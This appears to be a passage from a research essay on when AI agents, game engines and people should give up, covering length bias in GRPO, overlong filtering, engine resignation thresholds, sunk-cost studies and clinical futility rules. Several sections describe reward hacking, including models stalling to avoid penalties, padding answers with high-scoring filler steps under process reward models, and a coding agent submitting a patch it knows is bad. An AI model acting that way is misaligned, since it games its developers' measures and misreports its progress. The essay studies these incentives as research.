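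They also tried a penalty instead of blocking, and made it 15,000 points larger than the best score their agents had achieved. An agent could then never gain by dying on level 1, but the death rate did not appear to be heading for zero. In Pong, where they saw the same persistence, they found strong evidence that the agent kept forgetting how bad the penalised action was and had to relearn it. Ranking the endings correctly therefore removes the incentive to stall but doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop stalling.

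### The same incentives in language models

Training for language models can favour delay even when the reward does not depend on length. According to Liu and colleagues, the training method GRPO divides each answer's contribution to training by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token contributes −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages short ones more strongly. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula does not include it.

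Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with and without the divisions by length and standard deviation. They tested both versions on five benchmarks. Wrong answers became substantially shorter without the two divisions, though the paper shows this in charts and doesn't state the size of the difference. With the standard method, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving.

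*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two versions of a supervised training method. The version that trained on wrong answers as well as correct ones produced longer outputs. The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy, since *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same performance trends when it repeated its experiments with the corrected version of GRPO.

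A measurement in *R²PO* (2026) suggests that the effect can be small. The paper compares a model after 100 steps of GRPO training with one from late in training, using 100 school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5 percent, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. *R²PO* attributes the growth to the weaker penalty per token. But an improving model stops making mistakes on easy problems, so its remaining wrong answers come from harder ones, which may take longer anyway. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found across six mathematics datasets that longer answers are more often wrong, even when they finish well within the limit. That correlation would exist without any fault in training, so the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which changed the training method, is better evidence of a cause.

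These measurements all come from single answers to mathematics questions. A failed run by an agent that uses tools can be hundreds of times longer, so the same division by length would make its penalty per token hundreds of times smaller. It is unknown how much stalling this would cause in practice.

The problem of the lenient timeout arises when answers hit the length limit. Such answers are usually punished, but *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, notes that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long and may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. One alternative it describes, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off answers out of the calculation. Another is a punishment that increases gradually as an answer approaches and passes the limit.

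Overlong filtering protects bad reasoning as well as good. A wrong answer that finishes gets a negative score, while one that hits the length limit gets no score, so training never discourages running on. *VL Norm* (2025) tested overlong filtering and soft punishment on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Overlong filtering produced the longest answers of all the methods compared, probably because cut-off answers carried no penalty, according to *VL Norm*. Soft punishment produced the shortest, which limited the model's exploration and performance. Neither was effective in this setting, and the method that *VL Norm* proposes did best. The test covered only one task and one small model, but the answer lengths changed in the direction expected from the incentives.

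Some developers train a second model, a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. If the return is the sum of those scores, an agent can again get more reward by adding steps. Suppose a model writes five general remarks about how to approach a problem, each scoring 0.9, and then a wrong step that scores 0.1. The total is 4.6, while a correct solution in three steps of 0.8 each totals only 2.4.

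*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this behaviour in training runs. The process reward model scored steps that looked like thinking much higher than others, so the model being trained learned to write more of them and fewer attempts at a solution, without solving the problem. The opposite also happened, because the method penalised the answer with more steps when two answers had the same total score, and the model eventually put everything into a single enormous step. These reports don't establish how common the problem is.

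*Stop Summation* proposes a method called PURE, which values a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its steps. In the example, the padded answer is then worth 0.1 and the correct one 0.8, and adding remarks can't raise either. But an answer made up entirely of remarks that score 0.9 would still be worth 0.9, although it never attempts the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore claims too much when it presents the worst-step rule as a solution to the whole problem of thinking without solving. *Stop Summation* also recommends adding a reward based on whether the final answer is correct, and that reward is what makes an answer of only remarks worth less than a solution.

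## How do game engines decide when to resign?

Go and chess programs have resigned lost games for more than twenty years. Their developers add a rule that ends the game once the program's forecast is bad enough, rather than using a reward to teach the program when to resign. The best-documented rule is from AlphaGo Zero, a go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and it includes a method for counting false stops, meaning resignations in games the program could have won.

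### How AlphaGo Zero resigns

In go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Before each move in its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a possible line of play to a new position, and a neural network estimates how the game will end from there, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The program averages these estimates to value the current position and each move it explored. It resigns if the values of the position and the best move are both below a threshold (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The position's average includes bad moves that the search tried, so it can be low even when one good move could still save the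 game. Checking the best move as well helps prevent the program from resigning in those cases.

The training system automatically sets the threshold to keep false positives, meaning games that the program could have won if it had not resigned, below 5 percent. To measure them, it turns off resignation in 10 percent of the self-play games and plays those to the end. AlphaGo Zero plays 25,000 games in each round of training, so about 2,500 of them show what happens after the point where a player would have resigned. If too many of those players go on to win, the threshold is too high.

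There is no substitute for these games, because a resigned game ends before anyone can see whether the player could have won it. Experts can sometimes work it out afterwards. Winter's *Resignation in Chess* reprints an 1846 Paris game in which an English amateur resigned a winning position, as a chess magazine pointed out the following year. But nobody can analyse millions of games by hand, and a program that reviews its own resignations will tend to repeat any misjudgement that caused them.

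Early resignation can reinforce itself if the program never plays out the games it would normally resign. A resigned game counts as a loss, and the network learns its forecasts from wins and losses. If the forecasts for some kind of position are too pessimistic, the program resigns there and records a loss, which makes the forecasts more pessimistic. *Results*, the log of an open-source reproduction called Minigo, gives this as a reason for playing some games to the end.

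Early in the training of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's work, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied (Tian, Ma et al., 2019). The system recovered by training on equal numbers of wins for Black and White.

### Five percent of what?

Silver and colleagues don't say what the 5 percent is a fraction of. It could be the share of resignations that are mistakes, or the share of all games in which the eventual winner would have resigned at some point.

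Suppose that a player falls below the threshold in 2,000 of the 2,500 full games, and that in 100 of those the same player goes on to win. Then 5 percent of resignations would be mistakes, affecting 4 percent of all games. The two figures are close because most games reach a point where one side looks lost. If players fell below the threshold in only 200 games and still came back in 100, mistakes would again affect 4 percent of all games, but half of all resignations would be wrong. An agent that rarely concedes could therefore have a low rate of false stops as a share of all games but a high rate as a share of its resignations.

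Two reproductions of AlphaGo Zero suggest, but don't establish, that DeepMind's 5 percent is a share of all games. Minigo's developers chose an early threshold by looking at how close eventual winners had come to resigning. Tian and colleagues aim for a "5% false positive rate", which in statistics usually means the share of winners the rule would have stopped. They adjust the threshold by tracking a quantile over recent games, which fits that definition.

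### How many games to play out

Playing games out uses computing time, so developers have to decide how many to play out. If a full game takes twice as many moves as a resigned one, playing out 10 percent of games takes 45 percent fewer moves than playing out all of them.

Minigo's developers tried several values for the share of games played to the end without resignation. They started at zero, moved to 5 percent, and later suspected that this was too low. Resigned games contain no endgames, so a program that trains on too few full games forgets how to play endgames. They raised the share to 20 percent, but then worried that too much of the training data came from positions where the result was no longer in doubt. They settled on 10 percent. The best versions from that run convincingly beat the best from the previous run, but the developers had also changed the learning rate and other settings,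 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new share.

The measurement can also arrive too late. In one Minigo run, an experimental change to the search made the false-positive rate fluctuate uncontrollably. The games with resignation finished sooner than the full games the developers needed to set the threshold, so each new version of the network played most of its games under a threshold set for an earlier version.

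KataGo, an open-source go program, never resigns in self-play. Instead, once the losing side's winning chance has been below 5 percent for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less before each move and keeps fewer of the positions for training, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020). The chance of keeping a position falls from 1 when the winning chance is 5 percent to 0.1 when it is zero. Wu argues that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning, gives less biased training data and removes the need to monitor wrong resignations. Wu tested the effect of removing several of KataGo's techniques, but not this one. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, was also playing all its training games to the end in 2018, according to *Results*.

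### Resigning in matches

In a match, resigning saves time but scores the same as losing. AlphaGo Zero scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a player with a winning chance *p* can expect 2*p* − 1 from playing on and −1 from resigning. Resigning therefore gives up 2*p*, or 0.1 at a 5 percent chance, and makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than that. If the time saved has no value, a player should never resign while any chance of winning remains. Buckle (2008) made this argument about a backgammon program in *why no resign from GNU bg?*, saying that the program should resign only when its position was "provably" hopeless, as a rational player with money at stake would.

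Other programs use a range of thresholds. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al.) reports that the original AlphaGo resigned when its estimated winning chance fell below 10 percent. In test matches, KataGo and its opponents resigned below 2 percent.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how a program calculates its forecast. Minigo's threshold usually ended up between −0.95 and −0.8, nominally a 2.5 to 10 percent chance of winning. After a change to the search, it moved to between −0.7 and −0.5, or 15 to 25 percent. With the old threshold, the new version would have played on in many lost games.

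GNU Go, an older program, measures how many points behind it is. *Bad game* (Pogonyshev, 2004) quotes the rule from its code. The program normally resigns only on a full-size board, because smaller games finish quickly anyway, and only if it is more than 45 points behind. It also resigns on a board of any size when all its groups of stones look dead and it has no move worth making. Pogonyshev looked up the rule after the program resigned a 9-by-9 game, which surprised someone else on the developers' mailing list.

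Chess programs often wait for several low scores in a row before resigning. Crafty's *resign.c* (2009) counts how many times in a row the program's score is below a threshold, and Crafty resigns only when that count reaches a set number. It also checks that the opponent has at least 30 seconds left, or gains enough time with each move, since an opponent in a winning position can still run out of time.

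Software that runs matches between chess engines applies a similar rule from outside, called adjudication. It ends a game and awards the win to the opponent when an engine's score has stayed below a set level for several consecutive moves. KataGo's developer compares new networks with old ones using a stricter version, in which both sides must agree that the loser's chance of winning has been below 5 percent for five turns. Waiting several turns filters out brief errors in the forecast. It helps less with lasting misjudgements, which affect all five turns, although requiring the opponent to agree may catch some of them.

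| Program | When it resigns | Training games played to the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | winning chance below 10% | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | value below an automatic threshold, with false positives under 5% | 10% |
| Minigo | value below a threshold that developers set by hand, later automatically | 0%, then 5%, 20% and 10% |
| ELF OpenGo | value below an automatic threshold, with a 5% false-positive rate | – |
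| KataGo | winning chance below 2% in test matches | all |
| Leela Chess Zero (2018) | never in training games | all |
| GNU Go | more than 45 points behind on a full-size board | – |
| Crafty | score below a threshold for several moves in a row | – |

### A threshold from 300 games

In *Can AI Resign at the Right Time in a Game of Shogi?*, Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with far less data. They had an engine play 300 games against itself at each of four skill levels and found the highest score that an eventual loser had reached. The threshold is that score plus a small margin. For example, if no player with an 850-point lead went on to lose, a player who is 850 points behind should resign.

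| Skill level | Threshold | Average moves before the rule | Average moves with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (strongest) | 850 | 166 | 110 |
| 15 | 2,950 | 141 | 112 |
| 10 | 6,450 | 134 | 116 |
| 5 | 9,999 | 121 | 121 |

Stronger players can resign sooner because their equally strong opponents rarely lose a lead. At the lowest level, players came back from such bad positions that the resignation rule saved almost nothing.

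The method is simple enough for a team with only a few hundred runs, but it relies on the most extreme game in the sample. One unusual comeback can raise the threshold a lot, whereas a 5 percent target is less sensitive to single games. Pan and colleagues attribute some of the highest scores to mistakes by the engine, and argue that the threshold should assume flawless play. But a comeback that depends on an opponent's mistake is still a win, so a threshold that ignores such games will cause false stops. The study measures how much shorter the games became, but not how many comebacks the rule prevented. Even if a rule causes no false stops in 300 games, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

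### Why losing engines play strange moves

An engine that keeps playing from a hopeless position often makes absurd-looking moves, such as threats that any competent opponent will answer. This happens because the engine maximises its chance of winning, so a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one.

*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues) describes the winning chance as an S-shaped function of the expected lead. Suppose the chance at a lead of *x* points is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*x*)). An engine that is 20 points behind has a 0.25 percent chance, and a solid move that recovers two points raises this only to 0.45 percent. A crude threat that wins the one time in a hundred the opponent overlooks it is better, even if it loses more points the other ninety-nine times. The engine has the same incentive as the driver who should overtake on the last step, or the coding agent that submits a patch it knows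 is bad.

The engine may also misjudge which gamble is best. When every option is almost certain to fail, a small forecasting error can change their order. Minigo's developers observed that their search "tends to go blind" when values are near the end of the scale. GNU Go's developers deliberately programmed some desperate play. Farnebäck (2004), in *resignation support in clients?*, mentions patterns that made the engine "thrash around for a while anyway" when all its stones were dead.

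SAI, the Go program that Morandin and colleagues built, evaluates moves as if the losing side had extra points, which brings the game closer to even. With 20 extra points in the example, the solid move raises the winning chance from 50 to 65 percent, so its advantage is easy to see. KataGo rewards winning and, to a lesser degree, the final score. Morandin and colleagues warn against using the score alone, because a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a likely narrow one.

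### Resigning against a weaker opponent

An engine that learns from self-play forecasts the result against an equal opponent. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones, so the engine may rate the stronger player's position as losing from the first move, even when that player is likely to win. The original AlphaGo gave three other programs a four-stone start and still won 77, 86 and 99 percent of the games. A resignation threshold based on games between equals can therefore make a strong program resign games that it would probably win.

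Reports of engines resigning too early are mostly anecdotal. In *Oakfoam early resignation issue in high handicap games?*, Lu (2017) described ten games in which the program Oakfoam gave GNU Go a nine-stone handicap. Oakfoam resigned eight of them. Lu thought it was ahead in all eight, but estimated that it would have won only four of the ten games without the fault. Oakfoam's developer suspected a bug in the neural network software. Lu said another program, Pachi, had the same problem until someone changed its threshold.

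Lu's workaround may be more useful than the diagnosis. Whenever Oakfoam resigned or passed too early, a script restarted it with a different random seed and had it choose again. If that failed, the script used another version of the program. With these checks, Oakfoam won eight out of ten games at the same handicap. When a coding agent gives up, a fresh copy that hasn't seen its reasoning could similarly check the decision, although it would miss any misunderstanding the two copies share.

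### What a coding or research agent lacks

Every game of go ends with a clear winner. A coding agent's outcome is equally clear only if someone has written good tests, which is more common in training than in ordinary use. A research agent investigating an open question may have no verifier. AlphaGo Zero's games must end within 722 moves, but an agent that reaches its step limit may have needed only a few more steps to finish the task.

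AlphaGo Zero's forecasts come from training on millions of games with the same rules. Agents work on tasks that differ in length, tools and difficulty, so their forecasts might be reliable for one kind of task and not for another. Their training may not even produce forecasts for unfinished runs. GRPO, for example, only compares finished attempts with each other. To use AlphaGo Zero's method, an agent's forecasts have to be lower for hopeless runs than for promising ones, including on tasks unlike those used to set the threshold. They don't have to be accurate probabilities, since the method finds a suitable threshold either way.

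Agents also produce far less data. With 2,500 full games, a false-positive rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. With 100 full runs of an agent, five false stops would be consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 11 percent. Each run might take hours, whereas AlphaGo Zero plays a move in less than half a second.

The difference in rewards limits the analogy even more. For a go engine, resigning and losing both score −1, so an engine that could choose to resign would have no incentive to do it early, or at all while it still had a chance of winning. The resignation threshold therefore has to be set externally. A reward that teaches a coding agent to concede can make it quit too early, a risk that go engines don't face. A go resignation also carries no information beyond the result, while an agent's concession should explain what went wrong. Engines are therefore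 better evidence for an external stopping rule, such as a monitor that ends an agent's run, than for training the agent to give up by itself.

A team with such a stopping rule and a reliable verifier can still copy AlphaGo Zero's most useful step by switching the rule off in a random tenth of runs, recording when it would have stopped each one, and counting how many of the runs it would have stopped succeed. The team should report that count as a share of all the runs the rule would have stopped and as a share of all successful runs, because an agent that seldom stops can score well on the second measure even if most of its stops are mistakes.

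## When do people quit, and when should they have?

A go engine resigns based on its forecast, regardless of how much effort the game has already taken. People deciding whether to abandon a project also consider what they have put into it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and have mostly concluded that people quit too late. Judging this requires a standard for when they should have quit, and by such a standard some behaviour that looks stubborn or impatient is reasonable.

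### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. The stopping rule ignores sunk costs, but Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that people often take them into account. In one questionnaire, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. In the scenario, both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, so they could go on only one. Of the 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

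In another scenario, a company is developing a plane that radar can't detect, but a competitor already sells a faster and more economical one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million to finish it, but only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on the plane if the company hadn't started. Other students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average with the earlier investment and 34 percent without it. Someone whose forecast rises in this way will continue too long even if they apply the stopping rule correctly. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher forecast caused people to continue or justified a choice they had already made.

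They also ran a field experiment in which a university theatre randomly charged season ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the other two groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. The evidence is weak because the sample was only 54 people, the tests were one-sided, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that buyers may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays.

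Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed that problem in their own experiment by telling 1,806 people the possible prices in advance. Each person then paid a randomly chosen price of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a counting task. Paying $2 more increased the time people spent on the task by only 1.1 minutes (0.09 standard deviations), an effect on the edge of statistical significance. A second experiment, on YouTube, varied how long viewers had to watch an advertisement before they could skip it. A longer wait didn't make people watch more of the video, and it made more of them leave before the video began.

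The average effect in earlier research is much larger. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 effect sizes and found an average of 0.50 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. Individual results varied widely, and training in economics didn't clearly reduce the effect. Most of the studies used imaginary scenarios, but that can't fully explain the large average, because other methods gave larger effects than scenarios did for decisions about continuing a project. The average may be inflated because null results went unpublished. Roth and colleagues' only check for this was to calculate that adding 148 null results would reduce the average to 0.2.

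Sunk costs clearly influence answers to some questionnaires, but their effect on behaviour is uncertain and may often be small. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) gave 395 people several standard scenarios, including some from Arkes and Blumer, and questions whether they all measure the same tendency. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) reran three of Arkes's later studies on people's wish to avoid waste and reproduced the results of two. Bogdanov (2026) cites a series of direct replications that failed to find an effect reported earlier for mental effort, which is closer than a ticket price to what an agent spends.

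### Escalation of commitment

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students to allocate money in an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. All of them then read how the divisions had performed and divided another $20 million. The students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave that division the most. Staw argued that they wanted to justify their decision. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

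In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people. The table shows how much of the $20 million the participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

| Results of the first investment | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
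| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People gave more money to a division they had chosen, by 0.41 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.49 in Staw's data. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, the reverse of Staw's finding, and having chosen the division made no more difference after bad results than after good ones. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were trying to justify a failure. A simpler possibility is that they had chosen the division they thought was better, and still partly believed it was.

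Two other replications were less successful. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated Staw's experiment with 365 people, who simply invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues also tested a different scenario, a bet on whether a bus would arrive in time, and found no effect of responsibility among 568 people. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research on escalation. It compared many possible causes, including sunk cost, but it predates these replications and so can't resolve the doubts they raise.

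Some people may be more inclined to persist than others. *When the Going Gets Tough* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2015) used a questionnaire to measure grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals. People with more grit kept working on individual puzzles even when they risked not finishing the whole set. In a game they were losing, they tried harder and were more willing to risk money to continue. They also had higher expectations of the task, which partly accounted for their persistence. The researchers measured grit rather than assigning it, so other differences between people could explain the result. Still, it fits the plane scenario, where people who persisted also had more optimistic forecasts.

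### Does quitting make people better off?

Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) reports an experiment in which people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a virtual coin on a website, more than 20,000 times in all. Heads meant making a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant keeping things as they were. People who got heads were more likely to make the change and, for important decisions, were happier six months later than people who got tails.

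People who quit by choice differ from people who stay, and a random coin toss removes that difference. Similarly, turning off resignation in a random tenth of AlphaGo Zero's games shows what would have happened if it had played on. The people who tossed the coin were also undecided. If people judged their own situations well, those who were undecided should do about equally well whether they quit or stayed. Levitt's result suggests that people become undecided too late, and so wait too long to quit.

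Levitt's result applies only to people who were unsure enough to consult a coin and who later answered a survey about their happiness. Those whose change had gone well may have been more willing to answer. Levitt also surveyed some participants' friends, which helps check the answers but doesn't correct for the people who never replied. Some changes were new ventures, such as starting a business, so the study tests change more broadly than quitting.

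Research on goal disengagement, the ability to give up unattainable goals, supports a weaker conclusion. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues (2003) surveyed 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who found it easier to let go of unattainable goals, and to take up new ones, tended to report greater well-being. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath, the correlation with quality of life was only about 0.08 for letting go and 0.19 for taking up new goals. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, so happier people may just find it easier to move on. The larger figure for new goals suggests that much of the benefit of quitting depends on having something else to do.

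### How long is it reasonable to wait?

People who seem to give up too early are sometimes responding correctly to uncertainty about how long they will have to wait. But if a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 30 minutes, the expected remaining wait is 15 minutes at first, 10 minutes after 10 minutes have passed, and 5 minutes after 20. Anyone who was right to start waiting should therefore stay, unless something else changes.

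Email replies are different because most come quickly, but some take days or never arrive. If the chance of still waiting after *t* minutes is (10/(10 + *t*))², the expected remaining wait is 10 + *t* minutes. That is 10 minutes at the start, but 30 minutes after 20 minutes without a reply. A person can therefore be right to wait for a while and then give up, even though neither the reward nor their preferences have changed.

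McGuire and Kable argued in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* (2013) that giving up on a delayed reward can be rational. They asked people to predict the remaining delay in several everyday situations, and in some of them the predictions grew longer as time passed. Their laboratory experiment, published in 2012, showed that people also learn from experience how long to wait. Participants who had experienced evenly spread delays waited longer than those who had experienced mostly short delays and a few very long ones. So to decide whether someone quit too early, we need to know what delays that person had reason to expect.

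### Leaving for something better

Ecologists have a similar standard for animals searching for food. Under the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of food intake there falls to the average rate it could get across the whole environment, including travel time.

Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the next four, and the walk to the next bush takes 2 minutes. Leaving after 3 minutes gives 24 berries every 5 minutes, or 4.8 a minute. A fourth minute would yield only 4, so it's better to leave. If the walk takes 12 minutes, the best average is below 1.8 a minute, so it's worth staying for the last 2 berries.

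A long journey justifies a long stay, because the next journey will be long too. An observer could easily mistake this for a sunk-cost error. An experiment can tell the two apart only if it varies the cost of the last journey without changing what people expect of the next. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007) in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to leave it.

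Real foragers usually respond to changes in the environment in the direction the theorem predicts, but they tend to stay too long. Constantino and Daw (2015) found both patterns in people harvesting virtual apple trees. Nonacs (2001) reviewed animal studies and found the same tendency, but argued that staying may be reasonable given hunger and the danger of predators, which the basic theorem leaves out.

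### Mice, rats and the problem of survivors

In 2018 Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and humans all respond to time already spent. Rodents ran between feeding stations, and people moved between galleries of short videos. Each offer came with a delay of 1 to 30 seconds, and subjects could still quit after accepting it. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) explain the key comparison in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. A subject that accepts a 15-second delay and waits 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, as does one that accepts 25 seconds and waits 15, but subjects were less likely to quit in the second case. The effect built up only after they had accepted an offer, according to the abstract that Bownds (2018) quotes in *When persistence doesn't pay*.

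Ott and colleagues objected that the two groups weren't comparable. A subject willing to wait 16 seconds accepts the 15-second offer but refuses the 25-second one. Subjects who accepted the longer delay were therefore more willing to wait from the start, which could explain why fewer quit. Their model of such subjects reproduced the pattern.

Redish and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, replied by changing that model so that it accepted every offer. This greatly reduced the difference between the groups, but the sunk-cost pattern remained just as strong. They traced the pattern to another assumption in the model, that the longer a subject has waited, the further its motivation must fall before it quits. So the model doesn't need selection to produce the pattern, though selection could still contribute to the behaviour of real animals.

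They also found that time already spent mattered mainly after bad decisions, when the remaining delay was longer than the subject would normally accept. Among people tested in person, however, the difference between good and bad offers wasn't statistically significant. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (2021) suggests by its title that attention also matters. The sunk-cost effect is probably real in these tasks, but it seems to depend on what subjects can see about the time spent and remaining.

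### Limits set in advance

One remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as failure. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), people who set minimum targets in advance committed less money to a losing course. Holding people accountable for how they decided, instead of for the result, also helped. The accountability finding has since failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record kept by a network of researchers who track replications. That failure doesn't directly concern targets, but it weakens the study's support for them.

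Fixed limits can also make people quit too early. In experiments published in 1995, Chip Heath found that people set mental budgets for projects and quit when the budget ran out, even when the remaining work was worth more than it cost. "Stop if we haven't reproduced the bug after two hours" is a better rule than "stop after two hours" because it bases the decision on whether the work is succeeding.

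People may also overcorrect for an earlier mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that abandoning a promising project too early can make a manager more likely to persist with a later, failing one.

### A different person to decide

If people persist in order to justify their own choices, someone else should decide whether to continue. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this remedy in a working organisation instead of on students and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*).

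The newer evidence is less encouraging. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a mixed outcome for Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 replication, which tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. A successor may also share the original decision-maker's loyalties. In the *Vicarious entrapment* experiments, people who felt connected to the first decision-maker escalated that person's failing investment too. A newcomer knows less about the project, so the remedy may replace some false continues with false stops.

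### Futility rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the most exact kind of preset limit, a futility rule that stops a trial when it has little chance of showing that a treatment works. Statisticians often estimate this chance with conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect.

Suppose a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works as well as its developers hope, and a rule stops the trial early if the chance of a positive result, assuming the drug does work that well, falls below 20 percent. Lan, Simon and Halperin showed in 1982 that such a rule can stop only a few trials that would have succeeded. Out of 100 trials of a drug that works that well, an average of 10 would fail even without the rule. Each trial the rule stops had at least an 80 percent chance of failing, so if the rule stops an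 average of *n* trials, at least 0.8*n* of them would have failed anyway. Since 0.8*n* can't exceed 10, *n* can't exceed 12.5. On average, then, the rule stops at most 2.5 trials in 100 that would have succeeded, however often the statisticians check the data.

This guarantee depends on the forecasts. In March 2019 Biogen and its partner Eisai stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after a futility analysis of data up to December 2018. The analysis assumed that the drug would have similar effects in both trials. That October, Biogen announced that one trial had met its main goal once the additional data were included, and the other had not. Experts still dispute whether the drug helps patients, so the decision may not have been a false stop. But the question arose only because patients had stayed in the trials between the December cut-off and the decision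 to stop in March.

### Which findings apply to an agent?

The mathematics of waiting, foraging and futility also applies to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. An agent whose failures suggest that a task is infeasible is like someone waiting for an email, because each failure makes success look further away. An agent with other tasks to do should also give up sooner than one with none, just as berry pickers should leave a bush earlier when the next one is near.

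The bound on false stops also applies, but it is looser for an agent that often fails. If an agent succeeds on 50 percent of its tasks, a rule that stops runs with less than a 20 percent chance of success could wrongly stop up to 12.5 of every 100 runs, a quarter of those that would have succeeded. If the forecasts are too pessimistic and the stopped runs have up to a 50 percent chance of success, the rule could stop every run that would have succeeded.

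The survivor problem in the rodent experiments also affects studies of agents. Runs that reach step 50 differ from runs that end at step 10, so a change in behaviour late in a run isn't by itself evidence that the agent is responding to effort already spent. A cleaner test would be to give copies of one agent the same unfinished work, tell them different things about how long it had taken, and compare how often they quit.

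Regret, embarrassment about waste and relief at letting go are human feelings, and the evidence about them gives no reason to expect the same effects in an agent. It is less clear whether overly optimistic forecasts are also specific to humans. People in the plane scenario may have raised their estimates to avoid admitting a loss, but an agent could become too optimistic for a different reason, such as relying on a mistaken plan that is still in its context. Giving the decision to a fresh copy might then help, even though the agent has no pride to protect. The experiments on people can't show whether it would, because they mostly tested the effect of responsibility and seldom tested whether a newcomer judges the evidence better.

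## How can someone be paid to admit that a project has failed?

A newcomer can judge a failing project without having to defend past decisions, but usually knows less about it than the person who has been running it. That person is often the first to learn that the project is failing, but may gain from keeping it going. Economists have worked out how a company might pay that person to report the failure, and why the same payment can reward people who never did any work.

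### The price of an admission

Suppose a manager cares only about expected pay. The project has six months left and a 20 percent chance of success, and success would bring the manager a bonus of 100. The job also pays 5 a month more than the manager could earn elsewhere. Staying silent is worth 20 from the possible bonus and 30 from the monthly premium, so the company must offer at least 50 for an admission that ends the project.

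The offer costs the company nothing extra on average, because silence would also have cost it 50, and ending the project saves whatever else it would have used up. But 30 of the 50 only replaces the monthly premium that the person gives up by admitting failure. Without that premium, an admission would cost the company 20. Paying for elapsed time therefore raises the amount the company must pay for an honest admission, much as rewarding each step gives an AI agent a reason to stall.

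The danger is that someone who never tried can collect the same payment. Suppose the company has removed the premium, so success earns 100 and an admission earns 20. A manager who works hard is equally likely to get a strong project, with an 80 percent chance of success, or a weak one, with a 20 percent chance. A manager who does nothing gets a project with no chance. Working hard is worthwhile to the manager only if it raises expected pay by at least 45.

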